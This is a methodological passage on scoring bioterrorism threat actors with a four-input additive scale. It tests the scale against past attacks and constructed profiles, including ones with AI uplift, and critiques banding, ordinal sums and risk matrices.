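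No such attack happened. Anyone who said 100 per cent was wrong, but the outcome is little help in judging the other estimates, since ten years without an attack would not be very surprising even if the true chance was 60 per cent. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most of the documents citing it ignored the warning.

Forecasts in words are even harder to check. A United States commission wrote that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) changed the phrase to "very likely" when it reported this forecast. A probability of 55 per cent would fit "more likely than not" but hardly "very likely".

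Raters can agree on a best guess and still be very uncertain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked six subject experts and five strong forecasters to review his estimate of the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic, before any large improvement in AI. Their median answer, 0.1 per cent, was close to his 0.15 per cent, but their median range ran from 0.01 to 1 per cent, a hundredfold difference.

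### Three past attacks

There are few past attacks to test a score against. CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022) reports that only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons. Three of the best-known cases differ greatly in organisation and motive.

The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, had built a commune in rural Oregon. In September and October 1984, members contaminated restaurant food in a nearby town, hoping to keep residents from voting in a county election. They made 751 people ill, and nobody died. By August 1984, an outsider could have known that the commune was in a bitter dispute with the county, had armed guards and plenty of money, and ran its own medical clinic.

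Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese sect whose leader predicted a catastrophic war. It spent about four years in the early 1990s trying to produce biological weapons, and its attempts to use them caused no known illness. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed people, but nerve gas is a chemical weapon. At the start of 1993, an outsider could have known about the sect's prophecies, its money, the science graduates among its members, and suspicions that it was behind the disappearance of a lawyer who had opposed it.

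In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone, possibly because he feared for the future of a vaccine programme he had worked on. He died in 2008, before any trial. The ratings below assume that the FBI was right. Before the letters, his employers knew him as an experienced scientist with legitimate access to dangerous agents.

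The table rates each actor for the same attack, making at least ten people ill by biological means within a year, so that the ratings can be compared. The ratings are constructed examples based on the level descriptions in the earlier sections.

| Constructed ratings | Desire | Expectation | Knowledge | Resources | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee leaders, August 1984 | 2 | Unrated | 3 | 4 | 10–14 | 751 ill, no deaths |
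| Aum Shinrikyo, January 1993 | 2 | Unrated | 4 | 5 | 12–16 | No known illness |
| Army microbiologist, August 2001 | 1 | Unrated | 5 | 4 | 11–15 | 22 ill, 5 of whom died |

Both groups score 2 for desire because they showed signs of violence or readiness for it, but no public evidence connected these to biological means. The microbiologist scores 1, assuming his security checks counted as a proper search. Outsiders had no evidence of what any of the three expected, so their expectation scores could be anything from 1 to 5.

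The totals would not have ranked the three by the harm they did. Using the middle of each range, Aum comes first with 14, the microbiologist second with 13 and the Rajneeshees last with 12. Ranking them by the number of people who fell ill reverses that order. Ranking them by deaths puts the microbiologist first and the other two in a tie. The order of the totals is also uncertain, because the ranges overlap a lot and a second rater could easily move any total by a point or two.

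A threat score leaves out consequences, so a mismatch between the score and the harm a group caused doesn't prove the score wrong. Police who had watched Aum because of its high total would have been right to do so, given its attack in 1995. An assessor can learn more from the individual ratings than from the ranking of groups.

Aum's rating for knowledge was probably too high. When analysts know that a group has a scientific insider, CTC Sentinel advises them to use the higher of the insider's and the group's capability scores. A similar rule would have credited the whole sect with the skills of its best-trained biologist. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites Aum's failure as evidence that organisational as well as technical difficulties hinder such attacks. None of the four inputs measures how well a group works together, and a rater may assume that a group with money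 and degrees works together well.

The score could not have singled out the microbiologist, because most of his colleagues would have got the same ratings. After his death, an expert panel examined his psychiatric records and found information that should have barred him from working with dangerous agents. An assessor who had read those records might have raised his desire rating to 2, which would have put him level with Aum.

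A CTC Sentinel article attributes about 17 per cent of recorded bioterrorism incidents to perpetrators with grudges, delusions or other individual motives. It leaves them out of its own rating scheme because their motives vary too much to rate consistently, and recommends judging each perpetrator separately.

### Why three cases can't validate the scale

Even a perfect match between the totals and the harm would have proved little. Three cases can be ordered in only six ways, so random totals would produce the right order about one time in six.

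All three cases are also on the list because an attack took place. A proper test would include actors who looked similar but did not attack. If 300 other groups and scientists would have scored between 10 and 16 in the same years, a total of 13 is weak evidence that an actor will attack, even if it fits the three who did.

Hindsight also affects the ratings. Someone who knows how these cases ended will be tempted to give all three actors 5 for desire, which would add 3 points to each group's total and 4 to the microbiologist's. Keeping to what people could have known beforehand helps, but raters still choose those facts with hindsight. The Rajneeshees' clinic stands out now, but in 1984 it was one detail among hundreds about a large commune, and most communities of that size would have wanted one. The threshold of ten people ill has the same problem, since it happens to be low enough to include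 the anthrax letters.

In a better test, raters who didn't know the outcomes would score a mix of files on attackers and similar actors who never attacked. Each file would stop before any attack and leave out names. An article in CTC Sentinel draws on a database of 107 biological incidents up to 2017, including plots and attempts to acquire agents, which could supply the attackers. Finding comparable actors who did nothing would be harder, and raters would probably recognise the famous cases whatever details were removed. None of those attackers had a modern chatbot, so the test could support the scale in general but couldn't show that it measures uplift correctly.

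Assessors can also write down predictions that can be checked much sooner than a prediction of an attack. They might predict whether a person they rate 4 for desire will take another step that requires sacrifice within a year. Surveys about AI and biology have already caught errors this way. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In Parry and colleagues' survey, forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, expecting far more novices to succeed with AI than actually did. After they saw the result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak also moved much closer together, although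 nobody yet knows the correct answer.

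## Adding the ratings and assigning a band

Once the raters have settled on four levels, the assessor adds them and looks up the total. Prunckun uses the same five names for the levels of an input and for the bands of the total:

| Name | Rating on one input | Total of four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 4–6 |
| Minimum | 2 | 7–10 |
| Medium | 3 | 11–15 |
| High | 4 | 16–18 |
| Acute | 5 | 19–20 |

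If an actor gets the same rating on all four factors, the band has the same name as the rating. Four ratings of 3 add up to 12, which is medium, and four ratings of 4 add up to 16, which is just inside the high band. Most actors' ratings are more uneven, so a medium total doesn't mean that each rating is medium.

Prunckun offers these cut-offs as an example and doesn't explain why he chose them. He says an agency can add or merge bands, and that the cut-offs should depend on how willing it is to risk missing a dangerous actor by setting the lowest bands too high. His threat scale doesn't describe the bands in words, so "medium" means only a total from 11 to 15.

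### Three constructed actors

The actors below are constructed, and each is rated for the same attack.

| Constructed actor | Desire | Expectation | Knowledge | Resources | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined novice, without AI | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | Minimum |
| Same novice, with AI | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 | Medium |
| Small group | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 | Medium |
| Same group, more knowledge | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 | Medium |
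| Same group, more confidence as well | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 16 | High |
| Well-equipped laboratory with no hostile aim | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 12 | Medium |

The novice's 3 for knowledge overstates the AI system's help, because a person with no laboratory practice can't score above 2 on the knowledge scale described earlier. A 2 would make his total 11, which is still medium. Either way, he moves up a band while his resources remain those of an ordinary household.

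The small group gains two levels of knowledge, perhaps from a better AI system and some months of practice, and its band stays the same. Then its members become more confident, and the band changes. Someone who saw only the band labels would think that only the confidence mattered.

The laboratory gets the same total as the novice with AI, although nobody there wants to hurt anyone. Its expectation rating also depends on how the assessor asks the question. The table gives the staff a 1 because they have no plan, and so no belief about whether one would work. If the assessor instead asked whether they would succeed if they tried, they might well say yes. That would raise the rating to 5 and the total to 16, so a peaceful laboratory would count as a high threat.

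Prunckun guards against this by dropping any group with evidence of only one or two inputs before he scores anyone. But this safeguard is inconsistent with his scale, whose lowest score is 1. In his worked example, the former employees get a 1, "negligible", for expectation, and he still gives them a total and a band. If a 1 means that the input is absent, those employees had only three inputs and belonged on the watch list. If it means that the input is present, every actor has all four inputs and he would never drop anyone.

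An assessor can avoid the problem by giving no total to an actor whose desire is 1. The laboratory would then appear as "no evidence of desire; knowledge 5, resources 5", without a band. But this rule would also have left the Army microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters without a band, since he too would have rated 1 for desire before the attack. People with that much capability may need checks that don't depend on a threat score.

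### Why most profiles are medium

Four inputs with five levels each can combine in 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 ways. Of these combinations, 85 give a total of 12, but only one gives 4 and only one gives 20.

| Band | Totals | Profiles | Share of all profiles | Profiles with at least one rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 4–6 | 15 | 2.4% | 15 |
| Minimum | 7–10 | 175 | 28.0% | 160 |
| Medium | 11–15 | 365 | 58.4% | 190 |
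| High | 16–18 | 65 | 10.4% | 4 |
| Acute | 19–20 | 5 | 0.8% | 0 |

The medium band covers 5 of the 17 possible totals but 58 per cent of the profiles. That is a share of possible profiles, not of real people, most of whom have no wish to attack anyone and would score near the bottom for desire. The share is more relevant to hypothetical attackers. If an assessor gives every type of attacker a 5 for desire, 125 profiles remain, of which 80 (64 per cent) are medium. None is negligible, because the lowest possible total is 8.

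A threat is labelled "acute" only if all four inputs are 5s, or three are 5s and one is a 4, so a reader can infer nearly the whole profile from the label. With a "medium" label, any single input could be anywhere from 1 to 5, and more than half of the medium profiles include at least one input rated negligible.

Zhang avoids this loss by keeping the ratings separate instead of adding them. Each imagined attacker has a tier on each of six attributes, and the profile consists of all six tiers, so no single tier decides how dangerous the attacker is. Five of the attributes have five tiers and one has four, which allows 12,500 profiles. Reducing these to five labels would hide even more than it does for the 625 combinations in the four-input score. Someone using the four-input score can keep the same kind of detail by printing the ratings after the total, in a fixed order. "12, medium (5-3-3-1)"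 and "12, medium (1-1-5-5)" are only slightly longer than "medium", and they show how the two cases differ.

### What happens at a boundary

An actor whose total rises from 11 to 15 stays medium, but one more point moves the actor to high. The totals next to a boundary are 6, 7, 10, 11, 15, 16, 18 and 19, and 279 of the 625 profiles (45 per cent) have one of them. Changing one rating by one level can move any of these profiles into a different band. Two careful raters will often differ by a level, so some changes of band will reflect only who did the rating.

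Moving the cut-offs changes which actors are affected but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agency with too many medium cases raises the top of the minimum band from 10 to 11. That takes 80 profiles out of the medium band, but it also changes what the agency would conclude about AI. If the novice gets the stricter 2 for knowledge, AI raises his score from 9 to 11. This moves him from minimum to medium under the old cut-offs but leaves him in minimum under the new ones.

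In Prunckun's method, the band also affects a later step. One of his descriptions of a target with "minimum" vulnerability is that only an actor whose threat is high or above can get through its defences. By that description, the small group can get through with a score of 16 but not 15. But the extra point came from expectation, so the group's ability did not change. To judge whether an actor could defeat a defence, an assessor should compare the defence with the actor's knowledge and resources ratings and ignore the band.

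Colour probably makes boundaries seem even more important. Many organisations colour their risk charts green, yellow and red. The Winton Centre, which studied how people understand risk at the University of Cambridge, found that coloured charts biased people towards changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use such charts, were the most likely to show this bias. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. According to the underlying study, quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, this advice may matter most where colours are arbitrary because no clear numerical cut-offs separate the categories. The study tested colours rather than words, so it is only a guess that "medium" and "high" have a similar effect, though it seems a fairly safe one.

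Other scoring schemes in biosecurity manage without bands. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes a common approach in which assessors multiply each score by a weight, add the results, and put the options in order from first to last:

total = (score 1 × weight 1) + (score 2 × weight 2) + …

The four-input formula is the same sum with every weight set to 1. A ranking needs no cut-offs, but someone always comes first, even if everyone on the list is harmless. It also doesn't show how far first place is ahead of second.

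*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a proposal for reviewing the risks and benefits of biological AI models, lists criteria for reviewers but deliberately provides no numerical rubric. Reviewers should still judge the risk to be higher if a model has a greater number of dangerous capabilities, if those capabilities are more severe, or if they apply to a wider range of agents. Omitting a numerical rubric avoids false precision, but two reviewers could reach different conclusions and be unable to identify the step where they disagreed.

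### Carrying a range through the sum

An assessor can also add up the lowest and the highest levels that raters give under the IDEA protocol, which yields the lowest and highest possible totals. For the small group, suppose the assessor is sure that desire is 5, and thinks each of the other ratings could be one level too high or too low:

| Small group (constructed) | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
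|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expectation | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Resources | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The best guess is medium, but the range runs from minimum to high. A single unrated input would widen the range by four points.

The ends of the range are less likely than the middle because all three uncertain ratings would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the assessor gives each best guess a 50 per cent chance of being right and the levels directly above and below it 25 per cent each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three ratings are one level too low is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 per cent, and the chance that all three are one level too high is the same. The group therefore has about a 97 per cent chance of being medium, so the assessor can report that band with some confidence.

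Errors often aren't independent, though. All three ratings might come from one informant who exaggerates everything or plays everything down. In the extreme case, the three errors always go together, and the group has a 25 per cent chance of totalling 10, a 50 per cent chance of totalling 13 and a 25 per cent chance of totalling 16. The best guess and the range stay the same, but the chance that the group is high rises from 1.6 to 25 per cent. An assessor should therefore record which ratings share a source.

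The same calculation shows how much distortion a band boundary causes. This table gives the results for the small group as it goes through its two changes, again assuming that errors are independent and that the 5 for desire is certain.

| Small group (constructed) | Best-guess total | Label | Range | Chance of being high or acute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 13 | Medium | 10–16 | 2% |
| With more knowledge | 15 | Medium | 12–18 | 34% |
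| With more confidence as well | 16 | High | 13–19 | 66% |

Raising knowledge by two levels increases the chance that the group belongs in the high band or above about as much as raising expectation by one level does, but only the rise in expectation changes the label. Reporting the chance next to the label would let readers see the effect of the rise in knowledge too.

To estimate how much AI changes an actor's total, the assessor should rate the change directly instead of subtracting one range from another. Suppose the novice's total could be anything from 7 to 11 without AI and from 9 to 14 with it. Subtracting these ranges suggests that AI might have changed his total by anything from −2 to +7. That range is too wide because it includes doubts about his desire and resources, which are the same with or without AI. If his desire is really 4 instead of 5, it is 4 in both cases. The assessor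 should leave those two inputs out. If AI raises his knowledge by one or two levels and his expectation by up to two, his total rises by between 1 and 4 points. The assessor may therefore be fairly sure that AI made him more dangerous, even while quite unsure how dangerous he is.

### Plotting intent against capability

Some cyber-security analysts keep intent and capability as separate ratings instead of combining them in one number. Piazza's training slides, *Quantifying Threat Actor Assessments*, whose capability levels appeared earlier, plot the two on separate axes of a chart called the Threat Box. The SANS abstract of the accompanying paper describes the chart as a tool for showing executives which attackers to prioritise. It is meant to help answer questions such as whether China is more dangerous than Iran to a particular organisation.

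Piazza rates each attacker separately for spying, destruction, disruption and crime for profit, so one attacker can appear in four different positions. Intent runs from 1, for an attacker who would hit any convenient target, to 5, for one who wants something that only this organisation has. The analyst then subtracts up to two points for restraints, such as close diplomatic and economic ties with the target's country. For capability, the analyst starts from evidence of past attacks and subtracts up to two points if the attacker relies on tools that others can easily get.

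Subtracting for restraints would also suit biological attack, since a group that fears losing its supporters is restrained in much the same way. But the levels on the constructed desire scale already take restraints into account, so subtracting them would count them twice. The capability axis is harder to apply to biological attack. Piazza treats reports of earlier attacks as the foundation of the method, because they stop analysts from simply imagining what they would do as attackers. There are plenty of such reports for cyber attacks but very few for biological attacks.

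In the four-input score, desire plus expectation gives a position on the intent axis, and knowledge plus resources gives a position on the capability axis. Both axes run from 2 to 10.

| Constructed actor | Intent | Capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined novice, without AI | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Same novice, with AI | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Small group, at first | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Well-equipped laboratory with no hostile aim | 2 | 10 | 12 |

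The novice with AI and the laboratory have the same total and band, but they are now at opposite corners of the chart. An arrow from the novice's position without AI to his position with it shows what AI changed, a rise of one on intent and two on capability. If a chatbot had only flattered him, the arrow would run along the intent axis alone.

A chart with two axes can't always rank two actors. The small group has the same intent as the novice with AI and more capability, so it is the greater threat. But the chart can't rank the novice against the laboratory, because each scores higher on one axis. This will frustrate an executive who wants a single list, but adding the two scores ranks them only by assuming that a point of intent is worth exactly a point of capability.

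The chart still adds some of the ratings together, so the hopeless student and the unwilling microbiologist from the discussion of intent would share a position on the intent axis. Printing the four ratings beside each point solves this for a handful of actors, but would make a chart with fifty unreadable.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which charts of likelihood against impact were not always better than text. The results suggest that people might understand such a chart better if its axes gave more detail about what each level means. For a chart of intent and capability, that would mean labelling the levels with descriptions such as "no laboratory practice" or "has taken a costly step" instead of just a 2 or 4.

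## Whether adding the ratings is justified

Suppose a group rates 3 on all four inputs, and a lone fanatic rates 5 for desire and 2 on the other three. The group's total is 12 and the fanatic's is 11, so the group looks like the slightly greater threat. But the numbers from 1 to 5 only put five descriptions in order, and an agency could just as well have numbered the same descriptions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The group would then score 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 and the fanatic 16 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 22, which puts the fanatic well ahead even though the descriptions chosen for each of them are the same as before.

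### What an ordinal scale allows

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, explains why this happens. He classified scales by how far people can change the numbers without losing information. The numbers on an ordinal scale, such as the one for the hardness of minerals, can be changed in any way that keeps their order. Temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit are more restricted, because equal steps on one must remain equal on the other. Averages and sums both assume equal steps. Stevens warns that averages taken on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal.

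If one actor rates at least as high as another on every input, and higher on at least one, his total will be higher whatever numbers the agency picks for the ratings. This is true of 50,000 of the 195,000 possible pairs of different profiles, or about 26 per cent. In the remaining pairs, each actor rates higher than the other on at least one input, and the agency can give either actor the higher total if it may choose the numbers for each input separately.

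Many statisticians think Stevens's rules are too strict. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) reviews half a century of objections. In one, a story by Frederic Lord, a professor is accused of selling first-year students unusually low football shirt numbers. Shirt numbers are only labels, so Stevens's rules forbid averaging them, but averaging them is a sensible way to check the complaint. Other researchers concluded from simulations that, for typical data, it makes little difference whether a scale has equal steps. Stevens himself admitted that the averages his rules forbid often lead to useful results.

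Velleman and Wilkinson mainly argue that banning calculations by type of scale does not work, because experience shows that the banned calculations can be useful. This is a good defence of adding questionnaire ratings when researchers can compare the totals with what people later do. It is a much weaker defence of a threat score, because there are so few biological attacks to compare the totals with. An assessor who adds ordinal ratings is therefore relying on evidence from other fields, where researchers have checked their results.

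They also quote Louis Guttman, who thought people should say which errors they want to minimise instead of asking which calculations are permitted. For a threat score, the errors are missing a dangerous actor and spending time on a harmless one. Prunckun weighs these errors only when choosing the cut-offs, and cut-offs can't correct totals that put two actors in the wrong order.

### Trading a low rating for a high one

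Adding the ratings also lets a high rating on one input make up for a low rating on another, which is called compensation. The table applies several rules for combining ratings to four made-up profiles, with ratings in the usual order of desire, expectation, knowledge and resources.

| Constructed profile | Ratings | Sum | Sum with levels renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Product | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
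| Group | 3-3-3-3 | 12 | 16 | 81 | 3 |
| Confident beginner | 5-5-1-1 | 12 | 34 | 25 | 1 |
| Fanatic | 5-2-2-2 | 11 | 22 | 40 | 2 |
| Expert without means | 5-5-5-1 | 16 | 49 | 125 | 1 |

The group ties for second on the sum, and ranks last after the renumbering, second on the product and first on the lowest rating. The beginner has the same sum as the group but less than a third of its product.

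Letting a high rating offset a low one is reasonable where an actor can exchange one thing for the other. Someone with plenty of time can recover from more mistakes than someone in a hurry, and a rich group can hire a specialist. Letting intent offset a lack of capability is harder to defend, because a stronger desire to harm people does not give someone a laboratory. It may drive him to spend years acquiring what he lacks, and the assessor can raise his ratings for knowledge and resources if they improve. Giving him credit before then treats the effort as if it had already succeeded.

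### When one missing input should rule an actor out

Betts remarked that a threat is zero if either intent or capability is zero. Adding the ratings doesn't reflect this, because high ratings on other inputs can make up for a missing one. Multiplying them wouldn't either, because Prunckun's scale starts at 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The expert without means would still get a product of 125, well above the group's 81.

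Multiplying the ratings also requires the stronger assumption that a 4 is twice a 2. An article by the publisher Wolters Kluwer describes the same mistake in British aviation safety guidance, which multiplies ordinal ratings and so implies that a "remote" but "hazardous" event is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" but "major" one.

*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* includes a clever test for unwanted compensation in a method for deciding which biological agents the United States should regulate most strictly. The researchers invented four agents that plainly should not qualify (one, for example, does not cause disease in people) and gave them the maximum score on nearly every criterion that the disqualifying flaw did not affect. They then tried thousands of sets of weights and rejected any set that let an invented agent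 qualify. About 96 or 97 per cent of the sets passed, depending on how the criteria were grouped. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs partly to let as many sets as possible pass, which makes this result less reassuring.

The four-input score fails a test of this kind. An invented actor with three 5s and a 1 totals 16, which is "high" in Prunckun's bands, whichever input is missing. Changing the weights can't solve this. Suppose the four weights add up to 4, as they do when each input has a weight of 1. Replacing a 5 with a 1 lowers the total from 20 by four times the weight of that input:

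total = 20 − 4 × weight of the missing input

The total falls below 16 only if the weight on the component an actor lacks is more than 1. The four weights add up to 4, so they can't all be more than 1, and at least one of the four incomplete actors always reaches 16. Raising the cut-off to 17 would exclude all four when the weights are equal, but it would also exclude an actor with four 4s, who lacks nothing.

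The same study proposes a logic tree that comes before the weighted scores. The tree rules out any candidate that falls below the threshold on even one criterion, however well it scores on the others. The researchers say this avoids "unintended numerical equivalences from weighted sums". They also argue that a knowledgeable adversary looks for obstacles he can't overcome, and often prefers the plan with the fewest drawbacks to the one with the most advantages. The tree and the weighted scores led to similar conclusions about which agents to regulate, but they used much the same data, so their agreement is only modest support for either.

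An assessor of actors could follow this order by checking for a veto before adding the ratings. Resources should rule an actor out only if he lacks something essential and can't get it within the specified period. The same goes for knowledge, if he also can't recruit someone who has it. Low expectation is a poor reason for a lasting veto, because one encouraging conversation could raise it. Desire is the most natural veto but depends on the weakest evidence, as the anthrax letters showed. If nobody has managed to rate an input, the assessor should never assume that the actor lacks it.

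### Adding levels as adding logarithms

The best defence of adding the ratings uses the same renumbering that upset the sum. If the agency numbers the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and multiplies them, the group gets 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 and the fanatic gets 16 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128, so the group is ahead again. Each extra level doubles the product, so multiplying puts all 625 profiles in the same order as the plain totals.

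Logarithms explain why. A logarithm counts how many times one has to multiply by a fixed number to reach another number, so it turns multiplication into addition. Multiplying 100 by 1,000 gives 100,000, and the numbers of zeros add up, 2 + 3 = 5. Suppose that the chance of a successful attack is the product of four parts, one for each input, and that every extra level multiplies its part by the same number k. Then:

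chance of a successful attack = c × k^(desire + expectation + knowledge + resources)

Here c is a constant that sets the overall scale. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sum of the four ratings times one constant, plus another constant. Someone who adds the ratings is therefore multiplying probabilities without having to write any down.

This defence is consistent with Stevens's objection. He allows logarithms, as in decibels, only for scales with a true zero and meaningful ratios. Probability is such a scale, since a 20 per cent chance is twice a 10 per cent chance. But the defence assumes far more about the levels than their order, and it holds only if four things are true.

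Adding the ratings first requires evenly spaced levels, and the constructed levels for resources probably aren't evenly spaced. An actor at level 3 lacks something essential and can't get it, while an actor at level 4 has enough of everything for one attempt. That step might raise the chance from almost nothing to a worrying level. The step from 4 to 5 adds only a reserve for further attempts. An assessor could rewrite the descriptions to make the steps more even, but would need to know the probabilities to tell whether that had worked.

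Equal weights imply that a one-level increase in any input has the same effect. Nobody has measured how much a level of knowledge or desire changes the chance of misuse, but if a level of knowledge multiplied it by ten and a level of desire only doubled it, a point of knowledge should count about 3.3 times as much as a point of desire, because 2^3.3 is about 10.

The defence also doesn't allow for a chance of exactly zero. Whatever k is, a lower rating only means multiplying by k fewer times, which still leaves a chance above zero. A scientist who would never hurt anybody has no chance of carrying out a deliberate attack, and no level on such a scale can express that, so the assessor still needs the veto.

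The last requirement is independence between the inputs, which AI makes particularly doubtful.

Even if all four hold, the bands become very wide. This constructed table shows their width for three values of k. The chances in the last column are upper limits, because they are calculated as if a total of 20 meant certain success.

| Each level multiplies the chance by | Highest chance in the 11–15 band, compared with the lowest | Chance at a total of 12 |
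|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times | 1 in 256 |
| 3 | 81 times | 1 in 6,561 |
| 10 | 10,000 times | 1 in 100 million |

The medium band covers five totals, so if each level represents a factor of ten, two actors labelled "medium" could differ by a factor of 10,000, while the top of the medium band and the bottom of the high band differ by a factor of only ten. BCS's *risk assessment frames of reference*, from a British professional body for computing, reports that steps of ten are the most common choice in scales of financial loss. It describes even a single step as too coarse, because losses of $12,000 and $95,000 get the same rating although they could affect a business very differently.

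A smaller k makes the bands narrower but raises the chance at the bottom of the scale. If each level only doubles the chance, the lowest possible total still means a chance of 1 in 65,536, which is far too high for most people who would get four 1s. The assessor can lower every chance by the same proportion, but then the top of the scale no longer means near-certain success. Anyone who defends adding has to choose a k and accept the chances it implies at both ends of the scale.

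### One cause, two ratings

A chatbot that teaches a man some biology will usually also make him more confident. His ratings for knowledge and expectation each rise by one level, so a single cause adds two to his total. If each level doubles the chance of a successful attack, the assessor has concluded that the chatbot made one four times as likely.

That may be right. If greater confidence makes the man twice as likely to try, and greater knowledge makes an attempt twice as likely to succeed, a successful attack becomes four times as likely. The mistake occurs when the assessor has no separate evidence of the man's confidence and raises the expectation rating only because the knowledge rating has risen. This counts one piece of evidence twice, so an increase that should have been twofold becomes fourfold. If each level represents a factor of ten, an increase that should have been tenfold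 becomes a hundredfold.

Probabilities can be multiplied even when the inputs aren't independent, as long as each rating takes the previous ones as given. The assessor would rate desire, then how confident a person with that desire is, then how likely a person with that desire and confidence is to have adequate knowledge, and so on. Raters who score the four inputs separately haven't done this, and the written levels for the inputs don't require it.

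Ignoring such connections can make a large difference when an assessor scores a population. Suppose 10 people in 100 want to carry out an attack and 10 in 100 are able to. Multiplying the two shares gives 1 per cent, or one dangerous person. But the same shares could mean ten dangerous people, if those who want to attack are also the ones who are able to, or none, if the two groups don't overlap.

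More knowledge can also make an actor less confident. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker choosing between two plans, with success chances of 30 and 60 per cent. Without more information, he tries the better one. If he can find out beforehand whether each plan would work, he gives up when neither would, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent. The chance of an attempt therefore falls from 100 to 72 per cent.

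Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk to the defender in their example and conclude that better information for attackers may reduce threats. But every attempt by the well-informed attacker succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent. The information prevents only the attempts that would have failed. His knowledge rating could rise and his expectation rating fall by the same amount, leaving the total threat score unchanged even though he is more likely to succeed.

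Their paper also considers an attacker's patience. An attacker who waits until he thinks success is nearly certain will attack later than one who accepts even odds, but will succeed more often. The two could have identical ratings at the start. Patience determines how likely success must seem to an attacker before he acts, and is distinct from both desire and expectation.

### Cox's criticism of matrices and products

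*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines risk matrices, charts that turn ratings of frequency and severity into a priority such as "high". Cox reports that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10 per cent). They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard ranks the smaller of two fuel-leak risks higher.

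Cox's worst case arises when the likelier hazards are also milder. He says matrices can then be "worse than useless", because a random choice would do better. For example, suppose a matrix measures both chance and harm from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. A hazard is "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. Suppose also that chance and harm add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a chance of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 is "low", with a risk (chance times harm) of 0.14. A hazard with a chance of 0.7 and a harm of 0.05 is "medium", but its risk is only 0.035. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low one.

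Cox was not writing about threat scores, and his 10 per cent figure doesn't apply to them. His worst case may, though, because the people on an agency's list who rate high on intent could easily rate low on capability, and vice versa. Some people are on the list because they made threats, and others because they have access to a laboratory. Somebody with neither would not be on it, and few people have both. In the most extreme case, intent and capability add up to 12 for everybody, so the total can't distinguish a person with 6 and 6 from a person with 10 and 2. By contrast, Wolters Kluwer's article quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful when the two ratings rise together. Any numbering would then put most pairs in the same order.

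In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), Cox criticizes a formula that American agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. "Threat" in this formula means the probability of an attack, so a threat score of 12 doesn't belong in it. Cox objects that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors, that the risks it produces don't simply add up across targets, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. The results also don't show how to divide a budget, because a large risk may be expensive to reduce and a small one cheap.

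The correlations exist because attackers choose their targets. A planner who notices that a building is badly defended may decide to attack it for that reason, so its vulnerability raises the threat. Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the attacker with the worst options. These models handle the connection between threat and vulnerability much better than multiplying them does. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants, and the assessor doesn't know this about an unidentified person with a chatbot.

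Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, calling expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell later complained that Brown and Cox's toy examples don't show that their own methods would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, but a counterexample shows only that a formula can reverse a ranking, not how often it does so in practice. Brown and Cox also still needed evidence to answer Ezell's complaint about their alternatives.

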